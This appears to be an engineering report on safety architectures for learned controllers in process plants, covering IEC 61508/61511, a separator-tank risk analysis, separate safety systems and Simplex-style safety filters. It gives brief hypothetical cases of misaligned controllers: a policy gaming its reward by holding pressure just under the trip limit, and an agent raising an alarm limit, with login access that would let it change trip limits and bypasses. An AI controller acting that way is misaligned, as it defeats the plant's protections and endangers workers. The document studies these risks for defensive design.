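# Safety architectures for machine-learning controllers in industrial plants

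## How plants are controlled and how their risk is counted

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and automated factories run under automatic control. Sensors measure pressures, temperatures, levels and positions, and a computer compares the readings with targets and adjusts valves, heaters, pumps and motors accordingly. For decades engineers wrote nearly all the control rules, and a second engineer could check them on paper. Some plants now use learned controllers, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. Such a controller may be a neural network, a reinforcement-learning policy (a control rule that a computer arrives at by trial and error against a score), or an agent built on a language model. In general, nobody can prove that a learned controller will behave acceptably in every condition the plant might reach. Safety therefore depends on what surrounds the controller,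 such as other equipment, human operators or the physical design of the plant. The arrangement of these parts is called the plant's safety architecture.

Safety engineers faced a milder version of this problem when programmable controllers began to replace the electromechanical relays that ran plants' shutdown logic until the 1980s. Many distrusted the new controllers. Lundteigen (2026) reports in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that they considered software less transparent than wiring and harder to verify, and worried that a fault could stay hidden for years until a particular condition triggered it. Industry eventually agreed on rules for developing and testing these systems and counting risk, without ever proving the software perfect. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the rules from 1998 as the standard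 IEC 61508, and a version for the process industries, IEC 61511, followed. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies, though voting on part 1 of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

### A tank and its protection

Lundteigen teaches risk analysis using the example of a separator tank on an oil and gas installation, with figures simple enough to remember. A mixture of gas and liquid flows in through an inlet, the liquid settles, and the gas leaves through an outlet valve. The contents are under pressure and could explode if they escaped into the air.

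The basic process control system keeps the tank at its operating targets. A transmitter measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, which opens the outlet valve a little when the pressure is above target and closes it a little when the pressure is below. A second loop controls the liquid level in the same way. Both loops run continuously and correct ordinary disturbances. They cannot correct a disturbance that is too large or too sudden, and they may cause one themselves. For example, if a fault in the pressure loop closes the outlet valve, gas keeps flowing into the tank and the pressure rises.

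For that situation the tank has a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves. It performs one safety function here, a high-pressure shutdown, which *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes step by step. A dedicated transmitter sends the pressure reading to a dedicated logic unit, which compares it with a "high-high" limit set above the operators' alarm level. When the pressure crosses the limit, the unit switches off its signal to a small solenoid valve, and the shutdown valve on the inlet closes. A spring can close the valve, so that a power cut also shuts the inlet. Engineers call this fail-safe design. Its drawback is unwanted stops, because a blown fuse can also halt production.

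The tank is in its safe state when the inlet is shut, meaning it can stay that way without causing harm. Oil and gas plants can usually reach such a state easily, but other plants cannot. A chemical reactor may have to keep running until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could cause a runaway reaction, and a nuclear power station must keep its cooling water moving even when it shuts everything else down.

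The tank's last protection is a mechanical relief valve. If the pressure rises far enough, it pushes the valve open and the gas escapes to a flare, where it burns. The valve has no sensor, software or electrical supply, so it is not covered by the functional safety standards, which deal with electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. It still counts fully in the risk calculation.

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Introduction* places these protections in a longer series of layers. Process design comes first, then the control system with its alarms and operator procedures, then safety-critical alarms and safety instrumented systems, then relief valves. The series also includes fire and gas systems, physical barriers such as dikes, and emergency response. Regulators want the layers kept separate. For example, guidance from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety authority, treats emergency shutdown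 as an addition to the control system and to other safety systems.

### What a learned controller replaces or adds

A learned policy can move the valves directly. On the tank, it would replace the pressure and level loops, read the transmitters every second or so and output a valve position. Such a policy is attractive because pressure and level affect each other. Ordinary loops treat them separately, but a policy trained on a simulator or on years of plant records can handle them together. Its output goes straight to the valve unless the designers add something in between.

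A more cautious arrangement keeps the ordinary loops and lets a learned model or optimiser set their targets. Every few minutes, the model or optimiser might calculate the tank pressure that gives the best separation for the least compressor power and pass it to the pressure loop. Engineers can limit the range of targets with a few lines of conventional code, and if the optimiser stops, the loop can hold the last target it received. A bad target within that range still does damage. For example, a pressure target just under the high-high limit leaves the loop no room to absorb a surge.

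Language-model agents work from text as well as numbers. An agent can read alarm lists, shift logs, written procedures and an operator's request, then use the kind of interface an operator uses to change a target, switch a loop to manual, start a pump or close a valve. It acts more as a supervisor above the loops than as a replacement for any of them. It can also control much more of the plant than a policy that moves two valves, and its designers will find it far harder to list in advance every command it might give.

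Whichever form the plant adopts, the shutdown function and the relief valve can stay as they were.

### Errors without a broken part

Safety engineers divide failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from wear, corrosion, fatigue or other degradation. Nobody can predict when one transmitter will fail, but a large population of identical transmitters has a measurable failure rate. A systematic failure comes from an existing fault and recurs under the same triggering conditions until somebody changes the design, procedure or manual. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a smoke detector that works perfectly but is installed on the wrong part of the ceiling.

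The characteristic errors of a learned controller are systematic in this sense. A new computer with the same trained network will repeat them. (Language-model agents may vary their answers from one run to the next, but the variation has nothing to do with wear, and spare parts do not cure it.)

Unfamiliar conditions are the most obvious cause of wrong outputs. Plant records consist mostly of steady operation, with few start-ups, few emergencies and perhaps no example of a large slug of liquid reaching the tank at once. When such a slug arrives, a policy that moves valves will still output a valve position, but one extrapolated from other conditions. An optimiser will compute its target from a model that no longer fits the plant's behaviour. An agent facing a combination of alarms that no written procedure covers can produce a plausible but wrong command.

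The plant can also move away from the training data even if nobody changes the controller. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) lists data drift and concept drift among the problems that can appear in operation even where the developers complied with the safety standards. In data drift, the inputs leave the range that training covered, as when an ageing field sends more gas and less liquid to the tank. In concept drift, as the term is commonly used, the relation between input and correct output changes. For example, the outlet valve wears, and the same opening now passes a different flow. A policy or optimiser that was right last year is then slightly wrong, and the error grows each month. An agent has a similar problem when the drawings and procedures it works from no longer match the pipework.

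Programmers specify a conventional controller by writing down what it must do, but they specify a learned one indirectly, through the data and the score used to train it. Lundteigen counts this among the reasons why learned systems fit the existing software rules so badly. A learned controller can do well by the measure its designers chose and still act in ways they did not intend. If the score rewards throughput and penalises shutdowns, the best-scoring policy may be to hold the tank just below the high-high limit. An optimiser whose only aim is to reduce flaring may choose targets that keep gas in the tank for longer than anyone intended. An agent instructed to stop a nuisance alarm may raise the alarm limit.

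Lundteigen expects systematic faults to be the largest contributor to failures of conventional safety devices too, because manufacturers leave them out of the failure rates they publish. A learned controller therefore worsens an existing weakness in the counting methods.

### Hazards, demands and failure probabilities

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In this tank, the hazard is the flammable gas under pressure, and the event to prevent is overpressure, which could burst the tank. A demand is any event that requires a safety function to act, so each wrong closure of the outlet valve places a demand on the high-pressure shutdown.

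The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that a safety function fails when a demand comes. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also describe it as the average share of the time between tests during which the function is out of action, which is often easier to picture. The two are equal because the chance that the function is out of action at a random moment, when a demand might come, is the share of time it is out of action.

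What keeps a safety function dead for long is a failure that nobody notices. A shutdown valve may stand open for a year without moving, and if it has seized, nothing reveals the fact until a test or a real emergency. Let λ be the rate of such hidden dangerous failures and τ the interval between tests. At time t after a test, the chance that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. This chance starts at zero just after the test and climbs in an almost straight line to λτ just before the next one. Its average over the interval is half the final value:

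PFD ≈ λ × τ / 2

If a device has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. On average, the device is out of order for about 38 hours a year without anyone knowing.

The approximation holds for a single channel, meaning one device with no duplicate. It assumes a constant failure rate, a test that finds every fault and a repair that leaves the device as good as new. A complete safety function is a chain of sensor, logic and valve, and when their individual PFDs are small, they can be added to give the PFD of the chain. Lundteigen's sample failure rates per million hours are 1 for a sensor, 0.1 for the logic unit and 3 for a valve. With one of each and a yearly test, the chain's PFD is about 0.018, including 0.013 from the valve. Testing every six months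 would halve the total to 0.009. Plants do improve reliability in practice by testing more often, although this doesn't improve the equipment itself.

The formula has no term for systematic faults. Some are counted indirectly, because failure rates from field records include badly installed or maintained devices. But the failure rate λ has no obvious value for a neural network that errs only in conditions it has not yet encountered, and testing can supply one only within limits.

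### Risk reduction and integrity levels

The risk reduction factor of a protective layer is the factor by which the layer reduces the frequency of an accident. For a function that acts on demand, this factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand (PFD). A PFD of 0.005 means one failure in 200 demands and a risk reduction factor of 200.

IEC 61508 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each ten times stricter than the one below. A level applies to an individual function, such as the high-pressure shutdown, not to the whole safety system. The standard defines the levels on two scales, depending on how often the function is needed.

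| Level | PFD, for demands at most once a year | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent demands or continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
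| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The hourly scale exists because a yearly test is of little use for a function that faces a demand every day. If the function fails, the next demand will probably arrive before the next test, so the accident rate approaches the rate of dangerous failures. The scale covers emergency stops on machines and functions that keep people safe continuously during normal operation, such as railway signalling and many machine controls. For the continuous functions, the control system is also the safety system, so a designer cannot separate a learned controller from the protection as neatly as on the tank.

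The dividing line of one demand a year is somewhat arbitrary, and Lundteigen notes that engineers sometimes dispute it. It matters here because the tank's demand rate is exactly one a year, so a learned controller that caused even a few extra shutdowns a year would move the function from one scale to the other.

A function that fails more than once in ten demands does not qualify as a safety function. Lundteigen considers it generally unfeasible to claim a PFD below 0.00001, partly because nobody could collect the statistics to support it. Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2, occasionally SIL 3, and combine several layers of protection. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 because it has few other protections.

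A SIL also sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. This requirement is meant to address systematic faults, which a calculated PFD captures poorly. Higher levels have stricter requirements for documentation, programming languages, reviews and testing. They also bring rules about spare hardware, which Lundteigen describes as a check on designers who use optimistic failure rates in the formula. In her example, the tank's shutdown function at SIL 2 can use a single valve and a single logic unit but needs a second pressure transmitter, because too many of the transmitter's possible failures would be both dangerous and hidden.

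### The tank in a layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, puts these quantities into one table. It follows a study in which specialists go through the plant section by section and ask what could go wrong. For each serious outcome, they list the causes, estimate how often each occurs, and enter the failure probability of every layer that could stop it. They multiply the numbers in each row, add the results, and compare the total with the frequency the company or the authorities will tolerate.

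In the simplest version of the tank, the only cause of overpressure is the outlet valve closing wrongly, which happens once a year. The tolerable frequency of overpressure is once in 1,000 years, so the protection must make overpressure 1,000 times less frequent than the wrong valve closure.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Outlet valve closes wrongly | 1 per year |
| Control system as a protective layer | 1 (no credit) |
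| High-pressure shutdown fails | 0.01 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.1 |
| Overpressure | 0.001 per year, or once in 1,000 years |

The shutdown function reduces the risk by a factor of 100 and the relief valve by a factor of 10, which together give exactly the factor of 1,000 that the tank needs. The shutdown function's PFD of 0.01 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A strict reading of the bands puts it in SIL 1, but Lundteigen conservatively requires SIL 2.

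LOPA lets the analyst credit ordinary control as protection only when the cause lies outside the control system, and then with a failure probability no lower than 0.1. Here the outlet valve belongs to the control system, so the control system gets no credit. The same rule applies to a learned controller. If its own error closes the valve, its good performance at other times does not count as protection against that error. The controller can, however, change the top line, the frequency of wrong closures. If they rose from one a year to two, overpressure would occur once in 500 years, even with every protective layer working as intended.

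When the total is too high, the usual remedy is to add another layer. Lundteigen works through a stricter version of the tank example, in which the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years and the existing layers reduce the actual frequency only to once in 833 years. The added layer is a shutdown function that opens valves to the flare from a separate emergency system. Its PFD is 0.05, which is only SIL 1, but it reduces the frequency by a factor of 20, to about once in 16,667 years, which meets the target.

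### Why the layers must be independent

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) derives the formula behind the table: the expected number of accidents per year equals the expected number of initiating events per year times the probability that all the layers fail together. It holds for any distribution of the initiating events. For the tank, the probability that both layers fail is the probability that the shutdown fails times the probability that the relief valve fails given that the shutdown has failed. The analyst can write this as 0.01 × 0.1 only if the two failures are independent. Tantawy and colleagues suspect that the convenience of this simplification is a large part of why industry adopted LOPA.

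The cause must also be independent of the layers. Suppose the control loop and the shutdown function share one pressure transmitter, which sticks at a low reading once in ten years. The controller responds to the false reading by closing the outlet valve to raise the pressure, and the shutdown logic does nothing because it receives the same reading. Only the relief valve remains, so overpressure from this cause occurs once in 100 years (0.1 per year × 0.1 chance that the valve fails). An analyst who still multiplied by 0.01 for the shutdown function would calculate once in 10,000 years, underestimating the frequency by a factor of 100.

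A single cause that disables two or more layers is a common-cause failure. Separate transmitters remove the one just described, and a mechanical relief valve has no software, so it cannot share a software fault with another layer. Other connections are easier to miss. Tantawy and colleagues point out that even plants with strictly separate control and safety hardware often join the two systems by a data link so that operators can see readings from both. An intruder who takes over the control system can then use the link to reach the safety system, which makes the probability of losing both higher than the product of their separate probabilities. If the link is absent or fully secure, their equations reduce to that product. They study outside attacks, but a learned controller is also on the control side of that link.

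### Five views and three questions

Engineers and researchers have proposed five broad ways to keep a plant safe when its controller comes from training:

- Leave the protection to a separate, conventional safety system with nothing learned in it, which takes the plant to a safe state when it crosses a limit.
- Put a verified safety filter between the controller and the valves. The filter checks each command and replaces any that would take the plant out of its safe set, the states from which some available action can always keep it within limits.
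- Keep operators in charge, with the information, time and authority to overrule the controller.
- Allow learned components to perform safety functions themselves, under a rating that fixes how much risk reduction they may claim.
- Redesign the plant or the task so that a wrong command can do little harm, for example with a tank strong enough for the highest pressure the inlet can deliver.

A plant can combine several of these architectures. Their advocates disagree about whether the protection stays independent of the learned controller, how low a failure rate anyone can show for a learned component, and how much evidence there is from plants already running under learned controllers.

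## The case for a separate conventional safety system

When nobody can prove a controller safe, the established practice among process engineers is to let it optimise the process but not rely on it to reduce risk. On the separator tank, a learned controller may adjust the outlet valve continuously, but the entire 1,000-fold risk reduction the plant requires still comes from the high-pressure shutdown and the relief valve, neither of which uses machine learning.

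The main advantage of a separate conventional safety system is that engineers don't have to predict how the controller will fail. In a pressurized tank, for example, the shutdown closes the inlet when the pressure exceeds a limit, whether the cause is a worn valve, an operator's mistake or a neural network. Engineers can calculate how fast the pressure can rise from the properties of the pipes, valves and gas. They can also test the shutdown by simulating a high pressure at the transmitter and checking that the inlet valve closes. A learned controller allows no comparable test, because its worst errors may occur in conditions that nobody thought to try.

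Separation also makes the controller easier to change. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, notes that plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems. Retraining a controller every month widens that gap. If the controller ran on the safety system's equipment and could harm a safety function, IEC 61511-1 (second edition, 2016) would count it as part of the safety system and require it to meet the strictest SIL of any function it could affect. A neural network would struggle to meet that requirement even once, and it would have to meet it again after every retraining.

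### What has to be separate

Separation matters most for sensors, because one failure of a shared sensor can both cause the dangerous event and disable the protection, as with the stuck pressure transmitter described earlier. IEC 61511-1 forbids sharing such a device unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The guidance to the first edition (IEC, 2003, since replaced by a 2016 version) said that this is difficult to show in practice even at SIL 1, and that separate, redundant sensors should be expected from SIL 2 upwards. Two transmitters on the same small connecting pipe are not really separate, because dirt can plug the pipe and cut off both.

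Developers of a learned controller will probably want the safety transmitter's reading as an extra input. An isolator can pass them the signal while stopping electrical faults from reaching the safety system. Comparing the reading with the control transmitter's also reveals a fault in either instrument. A computer can change a transmitter's settings, such as its measuring range, over the wiring, and IEC 61511-1 requires write protection on these settings unless a safety review allows otherwise. *Getting to the HART of the Matter*, a study for the oil and gas industry's LOGIIC security consortium, compared sending this configuration traffic through the safety system with sending it through a multiplexer, which connects one computer to many instruments. The safety system protected the instruments better, but only when its security controls were on.

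The logic unit, or logic solver, contributes only about 2 per cent of the calculated probability that the tank's shutdown function will fail. Ed Marszal, who runs the consultancy Kenexis, also attributes the failure probability to the sensors and valves, and thinks engineers in the 1990s were obsessed with the logic solver. But these figures cover only hardware failures. The reason to keep a learned controller off the logic solver is that its software could take too much processor time or overwrite memory, which could stop the pressure comparison even when all the hardware is working.

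On the tank, the learned controller moves the outlet valve and the shutdown closes a different valve on the inlet. Some plants use one valve for both jobs. IEC's 2003 guidance advises against this if the valve's failure would place a demand on the safety function. If a plant shares the valve anyway, the safety system should operate a solenoid that cuts off the valve's power source at the actuator. A shutdown then overrides any command from the control system, although neither system can move the valve if it sticks.

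Shared power supplies are a milder problem. *ICT security and independence* (Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues, 2023), a report for Norway's offshore safety authority, quotes the rule in IEC 61508 that systems treated as independent must not share a power supply whose failure could make them all fail dangerously. Loss of power closes the tank's inlet, so a shared supply threatens production but doesn't endanger people. Sharing a supply could be dangerous for a function that needs power to act, such as starting a fire pump.

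The network and the engineering workstation need more attention than they did when controllers were simple. Engineers use the workstation to load programs, change trip limits and set bypasses, which switch off a safety function for testing or repair. A language-model agent with a login there could do all of this. IEC 61511-1 requires access protection for these functions and prohibits plants from using the engineering interface as the operators' interface.

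Two systems that share no wiring can still fail together if the same people work on both. For example, a technician may miscalibrate the control and safety transmitters in the same way. The IEC 61508 rule therefore also excludes common operating, maintenance and test procedures, and the 61508 Association prefers separate design teams, with separate documents and test procedures. For a learned controller, this would mean that the people who train it cannot approve changes to the trip limits.

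### What IEC 61511 requires and what it only recommends

Much of this is advice. The central requirement, which applies to any plant that does not qualify its control system to IEC 61511, is that the safety instrumented system (SIS) be separate and independent "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". Notes to the clause allow the two systems to exchange operating information, and even to share devices if the owner can show that a control failure does not compromise the safety function. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal calls this backpedalling.

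Owners must assess common-cause failures between the control system and the protective layers. They must ensure that a communication link failure cannot stop the safety system from reaching a safe state. Unless otherwise stated in the safety specification, they must also provide a manual shutdown that bypasses the logic solver, and the plant must stay in its safe state after a trip until someone resets it.

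The standard does not require an air gap, different manufacturers or one-way data links. IEC's 2003 guidance says physical separation may be unnecessary if neither failures of the control system nor work on it can dangerously affect the safety system. It accepts identical technology in both systems up to SIL 3, provided designers address common causes of failure, and recommends different technology mainly for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

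The 2016 text mentions artificial intelligence in only one place. If a plant relies on past experience to justify using a general-purpose industrial controller as the logic solver for a SIL 2 function, the assessment must show, among other things, that the controller uses no artificial intelligence.

### Four layouts

Neither the safety nor the cybersecurity standards prescribe a layout, as noted in a handbook published by Packt. The 61508 Association distinguishes four layouts. The right-hand column of the table below shows how each applies to a learned controller on the control side.

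| Layout | What the two systems share | What a learned controller could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No network, workstation, logic solver or input/output modules | The plant itself, and so the number of demands |
| Interfaced | A simple data link between the logic solvers | Also any value that the safety logic accepts over the link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineering workstation | Also the safety controller's network connection and, through a shared workstation, its program, limits and bypasses |
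| Common | The logic solver, and usually the workstation | Also the processor or enclosure in which the safety logic runs |

What the controller can do also depends on its permissions. A policy that can only write two valve positions poses little threat to the safety logic in the first three layouts, but an agent with an engineer's login is dangerous in any layout where the workstation is shared.

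Srinivasan and Karimi (2025), in *Threat-Based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, report that air-gapped and interfaced layouts are declining because they lack data exchange or make it hard to connect different vendors' equipment. They report that integrated and common layouts, which bring savings from shared platforms, are spreading, although the 61508 Association found few common systems in 2017 and neither source gives counts. Srinivasan and Karimi warn that an intruder could enter the control network remotely, move to the shared workstation and rewrite the safety logic. Third parties can certify all four layouts to IEC 61508, so certification alone does not determine which to choose.

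An owner who follows the separate-system view would choose one of the first two layouts, or an integrated one with a dedicated safety workstation behind a firewall. The market is moving toward less separation, which weakens the claim that plants already have the separation this view depends on.

### Adding a learned controller, step by step

The designers list the outputs the controller can write and assume the worst about each, however unlikely. The tank has two such outputs, the gas outlet valve and the liquid outlet valve. If the gas valve is shut, the pressure rises. If the liquid valve is shut, the tank fills and liquid leaves with the gas. If the liquid valve is wide open, the liquid drains out and high-pressure gas follows it into equipment that may be built for a much lower pressure. Two valves have four combinations of fully open and fully shut, and twenty have more than a million,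 which is a good reason to limit the controller to a few outputs before analysing its behaviour.

The hazard study then lists each bad command as a cause, with a frequency. Nobody has a failure rate for the controller, but the team can work out the highest rate the plant can tolerate. The tank's existing protection layers can cope with one wrong closure of the gas valve a year, so the controller must stay under that rate in service. IEC 61511-1 requires the safety specification to record the assumed sources and rates of demand. The team should review that entry whenever the controller is retrained, because uncontrolled changes to a control system can raise the demand rate, as IEC warned in 2003.

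Next the team checks that a safety function handles each cause. The high-pressure shutdown handles the closed gas valve. An open liquid valve lowers the pressure in the tank, which doesn't trigger that shutdown, so this cause needs its own function, such as a low-level trip that closes the liquid outlet.

The safety function must also reach the safe state within the process safety time. This is the interval between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harmful event, and the function can use only the part left after the pressure crosses the trip limit. Suppose 30 seconds remain and the shutdown takes 20. If the learned controller can also open an upstream valve and double the inflow, only about 15 seconds remain and the shutdown finishes too late. The original designers may never have considered that combination, because two separate loops would rarely produce it.

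Data should flow only outward from the safety system. This is stricter than IEC 61511-1, which permits some controlled writing to it. The strongest device for enforcing one-way flow is a data diode, which Onshus and colleagues describe as a fibre-optic connection with a light source on one side, a detector on the other, and no return fibre. The protected side eventually needs updating, however, and sending a technician is slow and expensive, so many owners build a second connection for updates and lose the guarantee of one-way flow. NAMUR, a users' association for process automation, proposes one-way links for the optimisation software that plants add alongside their control systems, but explicitly excludes safety systems from its scheme.

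The remaining measures belong in the ordinary control system, where a fault in the learned software cannot disable them. Clamps limit the targets the control system will accept and how fast those targets may change. If the tank runs at 60 bar and trips at 70, the control system might accept pressure targets between 55 and 63 bar and let them change by at most half a bar a minute. For a policy that moves the valve directly, clamps set a minimum opening and a maximum speed. A safety filter is still needed to check whether a command within these limits is wrong for the current state of the plant.

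A watchdog detects when a learned controller has stopped running. For example, the learned controller might add one to a counter every second, and the control system stops taking its commands if the counter doesn't change for five seconds. The same logic can reject values that are missing, impossible or out of date. The watchdog can't detect a controller that sends wrong but plausible commands, because the counter keeps running.

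After a rejection, the fallback controller takes over, usually the conventional loop that ran the tank before. The handover should be "bumpless", meaning that the valve does not jump. A conventional loop keeps a running sum of past errors, and if that sum went stale while the loop was idle, its first command might be 60 per cent open when the valve stands at 20. Engineers prevent this by making the idle loop track the actual valve position and start from there. But the learned controller may have left the valve in a bad position. If the pressure is already high, the designers need a rule that moves the valve promptly to a known opening instead of starting smoothly. Engineers also have to keep the fallback loop tuned, because after three idle years its settings may no longer suit the plant.

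*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents measures similar to these as general patterns for safe AI: a simple back-up without AI, and a supervisor that restricts the AI to a safe subset of actions. It turns to voting among several learned components only when neither is available.

### How much credit the controller can earn

IEC 61511-1 limits the credit for an ordinary control system to a failure probability of 0.1, or a risk reduction factor of 10. Anyone who wants more credit must design and manage the control system to that standard. Lundteigen explains that the limit exists because nobody can argue that an ordinary control system exceeds the minimum reliability required of a safety function. In a 2025 Kenexis episode on this clause, Marszal stresses that 10 is a maximum, and that a layer qualifies for it only if it is documented, regularly tested and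 independent of the initiating cause.

The analyst cannot count a control loop as protection against an event it caused, but may still credit a second control-system layer with a risk reduction factor of 10 if it is independent of the first. When the cause lies outside the control system, the analyst may count two such layers. A standby controller that mirrors the main one does not qualify as an independent layer, because the two share firmware and other parts.

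The standard also limits how reliable analysts may assume a control system to be when its failure could start a hazardous event. They may not assume a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. This limit applies even if a vendor's learned controller has closed the valve wrongly only once in a century of combined operation.

The first column below repeats the earlier calculation for the tank run by a learned controller. The second adds a surge from upstream every two years, which would overpressure the tank if nothing responded.

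| Entry | Controller closes the gas valve | Surge from upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 1 per year | 0.5 per year |
| Controller as a protective layer | 1 (no credit) | 0.1 at best, 1 if it counts for nothing |
| Shutdown fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overpressure per year | 0.001 | 0.00005 at best, otherwise 0.0005 |

With full credit, the total is 0.00105 a year, slightly above the tolerable 0.001. With no credit, it is 0.0015, or once in 667 years. The plant can bring both totals within the limit by testing the shutdown more often. At the failure rates used earlier, a test every six months is enough with full credit, and one about every four months is enough without it. Refusing the credit therefore adds roughly one test a year. That seems worthwhile, because a large surge is the sort of rare condition in which a learned controller is least trustworthy.

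The plant can't claim credit for the clamps, the watchdog or the fallback controller against the learned controller's errors if they share its control hardware, transmitter and valve. They are still worth having because they can reduce the number of wrong closures. To claim the factor of 10, the plant would need a second, conventional controller with its own transmitter and valve to the flare. This would reduce the frequency of overpressure from a wrong closure to once in 10,000 years.

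### The category in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), officially recognizes this architecture. The technical report covers AI inside safety functions, AI tools for designing them, and "non-AI safety related functions to ensure safety for an AI controlled equipment". It describes methods but imposes no requirements. It also concentrates on the first two areas, so an engineer who wants detailed rules for conventional protection will find more in IEC 61511.

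TR 5469 also grades the use of AI by its effect on safety functions. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI used to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for which TR 5469 gives the example of a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate. Level D is for AI that has no effect on the safety function because it is sufficiently segregated and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled. A learned controller on the tank is at level C even behind an air gap, because each wrong closure of the gas valve places a demand on the safety function. A monitoring program that reads plant data through a data diode and sends no commands could be at level D.

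### What the view costs

A conventional safety system can respond to a dangerous controller only by stopping the plant. Marszal gives the example of a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the safety system cuts off the fuel before the tubes overheat and burst. Operators must then purge the firebox and relight it in sequence. Meanwhile, the product may go off specification, or a reactor or distillation column downstream may need a restart. Marszal gives no figures but calls the cost potentially very significant.

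Some companies therefore delay the trip if the heater tubes can withstand the delay, and have the control system turn the burner down to a minimum flame first. This turn-down is a control-system layer, which can be credited with a risk reduction factor of 10 at most. In a heater run by a learned controller, the turn-down would have to be in separate conventional logic to receive that credit.

Learned controllers may cause more of these stops, since the most profitable operating point is often close to the limits. Tighter clamps reduce both the stops and the profit. This approach also works poorly where stopping is itself dangerous, as in a reactor where the reaction has to run to completion.

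The more serious drawback is that a conventional safety system does not detect hazards that nobody specified. Each safety function monitors one condition, which someone must first have identified in the hazard study. For example, a policy might hold the tank's pressure steady by moving the outlet valve a few millimetres every second. Pressure and level stay well within limits, so no trip activates, but after some months the valve's seal wears out and gas leaks into the air. A conventional loop would rarely move a valve that way, so the people who did an older hazard study had no reason to consider this wear, and those doing a new one will notice it only if they ask how often the valve moves.

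## The case for a verified filter on the controller's commands

A trip system acts only after the plant has crossed a limit, and it can then only stop production. Many control theorists would rather correct the command that would take the plant past the limit. Their safety filter passes most commands unchanged and alters or replaces only those that would take the plant out of its safe set.

A verified filter reduces how much engineers have to prove. If they can prove that the filter keeps the plant within its limits whatever command it receives, they don't need a proof about the neural network, which may have millions of parameters that can all change when somebody retrains it. The filter can be a short piece of conventional code that stays the same through retraining.

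### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in 2001 in an architecture called Simplex. A complex controller that nobody can verify runs the plant. A switching rule monitors the plant's state and transfers control to a simpler, verified fallback controller when necessary.

Unlike a watchdog, a Simplex switch also transfers control to the fallback when the learned controller is running normally and its commands look plausible but would take the plant to a state from which the fallback could not recover.

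The switch to the fallback controller must therefore happen early enough to keep the plant from tripping. Suppose a separator tank trips at 70 bar, its pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a second, and the fallback controller needs 20 seconds to open the gas valve far enough to stop the rise. The pressure could climb 4 bar in that time, so the switch must happen below 66 bar. If it does, the tank stays below its trip limit and production continues.

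A proof of this covers the fallback controller, the switching rule and the model of how fast the pressure can rise, but not the learned controller. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) traces its checks on language-model agents back to this separation and cites a later variant, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose inner workings are unavailable.

Chemical engineers have adapted the scheme. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning design in which a supervisory layer accepts an action only if it meets conditions for safety and stability. Stability here means, roughly, that the plant keeps moving back towards its operating point. If an action fails, a conventional controller takes over.

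### Which states are safe

A plant can be within all its limits even when no command can keep it there. For example, if a reactor's temperature is normal but it is producing heat faster than its cooling can remove it at full flow, the temperature will pass the limit whatever the controller does.

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, explains this with the example of a vehicle approaching an obstacle. The vehicle can brake at up to 5 m/s², so at 6 m/s it needs 6² / (2 × 5) = 3.6 metres to stop. If it is travelling at that speed 3 metres from the obstacle, it hasn't crashed yet, but a collision is already certain.

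The largest safe set contains every state in which the vehicle still has enough room to stop. A smaller set also works if a known control law can keep the system inside it indefinitely, but the filter then has to intervene more often.

The definition also has to specify a range of disturbances, because nobody can keep a tank below its maximum level against an unlimited inflow. Engineers have to state the largest inflow they are designing for, and the proof doesn't cover a larger one.

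### Three ways to build a filter

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. It treats control as a game in which one player chooses the valve positions to keep the plant within its limits and the other chooses the disturbances to push it out. A computer divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the harmful ones to find the states from which the first player can keep the plant within its limits forever. A filter that switches to the fallback at the edge of this set is the least restrictive possible.

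The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. The simulated reactor and distillation column discussed below together have 41 such variables. Hess and colleagues call the method computationally intractable for high-dimensional systems, and list quadrotors, robots and aircraft as its applications.

Switching at the edge of the set can also cause chattering. The fallback brings the plant back inside the set, the learned controller drives it out again, and the valve moves back and forth. That would wear out the valve's seal, much as the policy that constantly moved the valve did in the previous section.

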